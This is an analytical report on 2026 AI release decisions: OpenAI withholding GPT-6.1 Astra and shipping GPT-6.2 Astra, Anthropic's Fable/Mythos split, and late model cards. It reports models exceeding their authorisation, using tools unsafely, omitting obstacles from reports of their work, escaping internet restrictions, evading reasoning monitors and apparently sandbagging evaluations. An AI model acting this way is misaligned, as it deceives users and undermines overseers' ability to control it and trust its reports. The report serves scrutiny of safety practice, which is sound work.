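GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in October 2026. On September 28, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling users what kind of work it had done.

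Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, states that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done. A different model had escaped its internet restrictions a week earlier. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify.

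OpenAI probably had relevant tests before it saw these results, because its September 3 system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. But without pass marks or the model's scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard narrowly or by a lot.

The company does publish such comparisons when they are favourable. On September 29 it launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports that this model failed less often than GPT-6 Sol to admit that a search tool was broken, obey explicit restrictions and avoid unauthorised results. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* adds that the model made no attempts to bypass automated safety review. Similar figures for the withheld model would have explained the refusal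 much better than the statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to hold back. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises nearly the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the token price, so the company still had a strong product for its conference. Sam Altman said that customers had been asking for a faster and cheaper Astra, which Sol came close to providing. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Releasing another badly behaved agent would therefore have hurt OpenAI more than usual.

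However, the refusal hurt OpenAI, which gave up a planned launch on the day Anthropic released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, and publicly admitted that its newest model had got worse in important ways. The safety explanation is also specific and fits the company's 2025 promise to let deception block a launch. That explanation is probably true, but the public evidence can't show how much the other reasons contributed.

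GPT-6 Astra, which had similar faults, stayed on sale after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that on the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute published its study of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders. If OpenAI's main standard was that a new model should not be worse than the last one, a new model only had to match GPT-6 Astra to meet it.

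### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the refusal. It had planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model for later versions, look for the problems' root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The plan is sensible if the tests differ enough from the new training tasks.

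OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. According to the passages thezvi quotes from the card, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

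Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize ten contracts, one of which won't open, and the agent confidently summarizes nine without mentioning the tenth. Every sentence could be accurate, and the user would still be misled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce such omissions. That helps Codex users, but a business that builds its own agent on the model may have to write and test similar instructions itself.

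Because the new model is more aware of being evaluated, equal alignment scores are weaker evidence that it behaves as well as the old one in real use. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since we should expect harder tasks and more misleading tests as models improve. This may be right, but the scores don't establish it, because they fit both a model that behaves about as well as the old one and a model that behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

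It is also unclear how closely the tested version matched the released one. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, so it adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests, which thezvi describes as a partial fix. This was a reasonable response, but a reviewer would want to know which tests OpenAI reran afterwards.

The name "GPT-6.2" also covers several models. On November 23, OpenAI introduced another version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, describes separate safety results for it, including better resistance to jailbreaks and slightly more unnecessary refusals. OpenAI was right to report its results separately. Anyone who cites a safety result for "GPT-6.2" should check which version was tested.

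Several outside groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and their results did not always agree with OpenAI's or with each other. In biology, OpenAI found a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra on its tests for the High threshold and a small overall improvement on its tests for the Critical threshold. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. In cybersecurity, Irregular found no improvement, but the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. In either case, OpenAI's figures alone would have given readers too simple a picture.

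The card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released externally at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. At launch, OpenAI planned to give the configuration that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

Even a card published on time can change later. OpenAI (2026) corrected health results in the GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the tests. thezvi noticed that OpenAI softened the GPT-6.2 card's wording about self-improvement on launch day. Corrections are welcome, particularly when a public change log lists them, but a reviewer should save a copy of the card on the first day.

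### Whether the same bar applied to both

One of Jain's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was how the model reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at an important part of this reporting, omitting obstacles more often. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard or lowered it for GPT-6.2 Astra.

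The size of the failures may explain why one model was refused and the other released. If GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 5% of difficult cases, GPT-6.1 Astra in 30% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 8% (invented figures), those decisions would be consistent. The number of bad results doesn't explain the different decisions, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on two safety evaluations and that GPT-6.2 Astra omitted obstacles more often in two tests. Some regressions will also be due to chance. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model no worse than its predecessor would appear worse on at least two of them about 26% of the time.

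Another explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra failed on scope as well as reporting, and that OpenAI fixed the more dangerous fault. OpenAI says that the 6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. An agent that fails to report a missing file is usually less dangerous than one that uses a tool without permission. However, a user who gets an incomplete report is less likely to notice that the agent acted without permission.

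The less comfortable explanation is that the pressure to launch had grown. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that by mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher overall score than GPT-6 Astra from the testing company Artificial Analysis, at a lower price. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. This pressure would have made a second refusal harder than the first and gave OpenAI a motive for leniency, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI acted on it.

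OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing both models' scores on the same version of each test, along with the pass marks and the dates it set them. The version matters because OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September. The system card for GPT-6.2 also has a section called "Blocker Deception", which does not appear among the deception tests in the original GPT-6 Astra card. Adding a test for a newly noticed fault is good practice, but if OpenAI chose the acceptable level after seeing GPT-6.2 Astra's result, the test could not have stopped that release.

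The table answers the eight questions for OpenAI's three decisions.

| Question | GPT-4o update, released | GPT-6.1 Astra, refused | GPT-6.2 Astra, released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria before results? | Partly shown: some tests could block a launch, but none measured sycophancy | Partly shown: related tests existed, without public pass marks | Partly shown: capability thresholds existed, but no public limit on omissions |
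| Released version tested? | Partly shown: OpenAI tested the combined update but did not describe a freeze | Does not apply | Partly shown: OpenAI adjusted refusals after a bad result |
| Testing time stated? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Who decided? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dissent answered? | Partly shown: OpenAI later explained why it overrode the testers' doubts | Not shown | Not shown |
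| Outside review? | Not shown: a sample of users tried the model, but they were not reviewers | Not shown | Partly shown: outsiders tested the model, with no public review of the decision |
| Conditions? | Partly shown: a small user test, then monitoring | Partly shown: more training and a search for the cause | Shown: restricted access to the more permissive configuration |
| Report out by release? | Not shown: OpenAI conceded that its release notes contained too little | Does not apply | Shown: published the same day |

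OpenAI could fill in the rows on testing time and the decision-maker by adding one line for each to a system card, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The 50 days between the two Astra decisions may include retraining as well as testing, so they don't show how long testing took.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to the public. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access. This launch is most informative about the seventh of the eight questions, because the conditions are part of the product. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra but uses the same name for the more permissive configuration.

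Releasing one version to the public and another only to approved users is sensible because it lets defenders use abilities that would be dangerous if attackers had them. Suppose that 100 million people use the public version and one in a million would attempt a serious attack with it. If the safeguards stop 98 of those 100 people, two get through. If 20,000 approved users have the restricted version and the same share are malicious, the expected number of attackers is 0.02, even with no safeguards. This advantage depends on keeping everyone else out, because a single stolen account could add more risk than all the approved users together.

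A reviewer should treat the two products as separate release candidates. They can share tests of the underlying model's capabilities, but each needs its own argument that harm is unlikely. The argument for Fable depends on how well its safeguards resist attack, since anyone who defeats them may get much of what Mythos offers. The argument for Mythos depends on vetting, account security and monitoring. Neither set of measures necessarily helps if the model exceeds its instructions, because an honest customer can also trigger that failure.

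Safeguards can also change what a benchmark measures. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to another model, according to Mynavi News. The resulting score may be a fair estimate of the underlying model's ability, but it doesn't describe everything a Fable customer gets. For the second question, the "released version" therefore includes the model that takes over and the rules for switching to it. A safety test that skips those tasks would also leave out part of the released version.

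### Gemini 4 and the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 under an "experimental" label and published its model card about three weeks later, so the answer to the eighth question is clearly no. The label shouldn't change that answer. People can misuse a model whether or not its developer considers it finished, so the model card should be due by the first day outsiders have access.

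Other developers besides Google also published late. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, from May 2025, describes safety reports that were missing at launch, took months to appear or never came out. It adds that xAI had just missed its deadline for a safety report. OpenAI responded to such criticism with a public page of test results that it promised to update periodically. The page is useful for following a model over time, but because it changes, it can't replace a dated report on what the developer knew at launch.

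A card may be late for at least two reasons, and the publication date alone isn't enough to tell which applies. The developer may have finished testing and been slow to write up the results, which inconveniences outsiders but doesn't affect the quality of the release decision. Or it may have released the model before testing was complete, in which case the results could not have informed the decision.

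Gemini 4 is a harder test of Google's practice because the stakes are now much higher. Press coverage has focused on how it compares with commercial rivals. Mynavi News, for example, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. A reviewer can't answer any of the eight questions from such scores. To compare Gemini 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reviewer should compare the date of Gemini 4's first model card with the first day of outside access, counting previews and paid API access as well as the consumer app.

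A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice now has to send the AI Office at least an interim report by the time a model goes on the market. The developer may therefore have finished a confidential assessment even if the public model card is late, so a late card is weaker evidence of an unfinished assessment than it was in 2025. If model cards gave each test's start and end dates, outsiders could tell a slow write-up from a test that came too late to affect the release.
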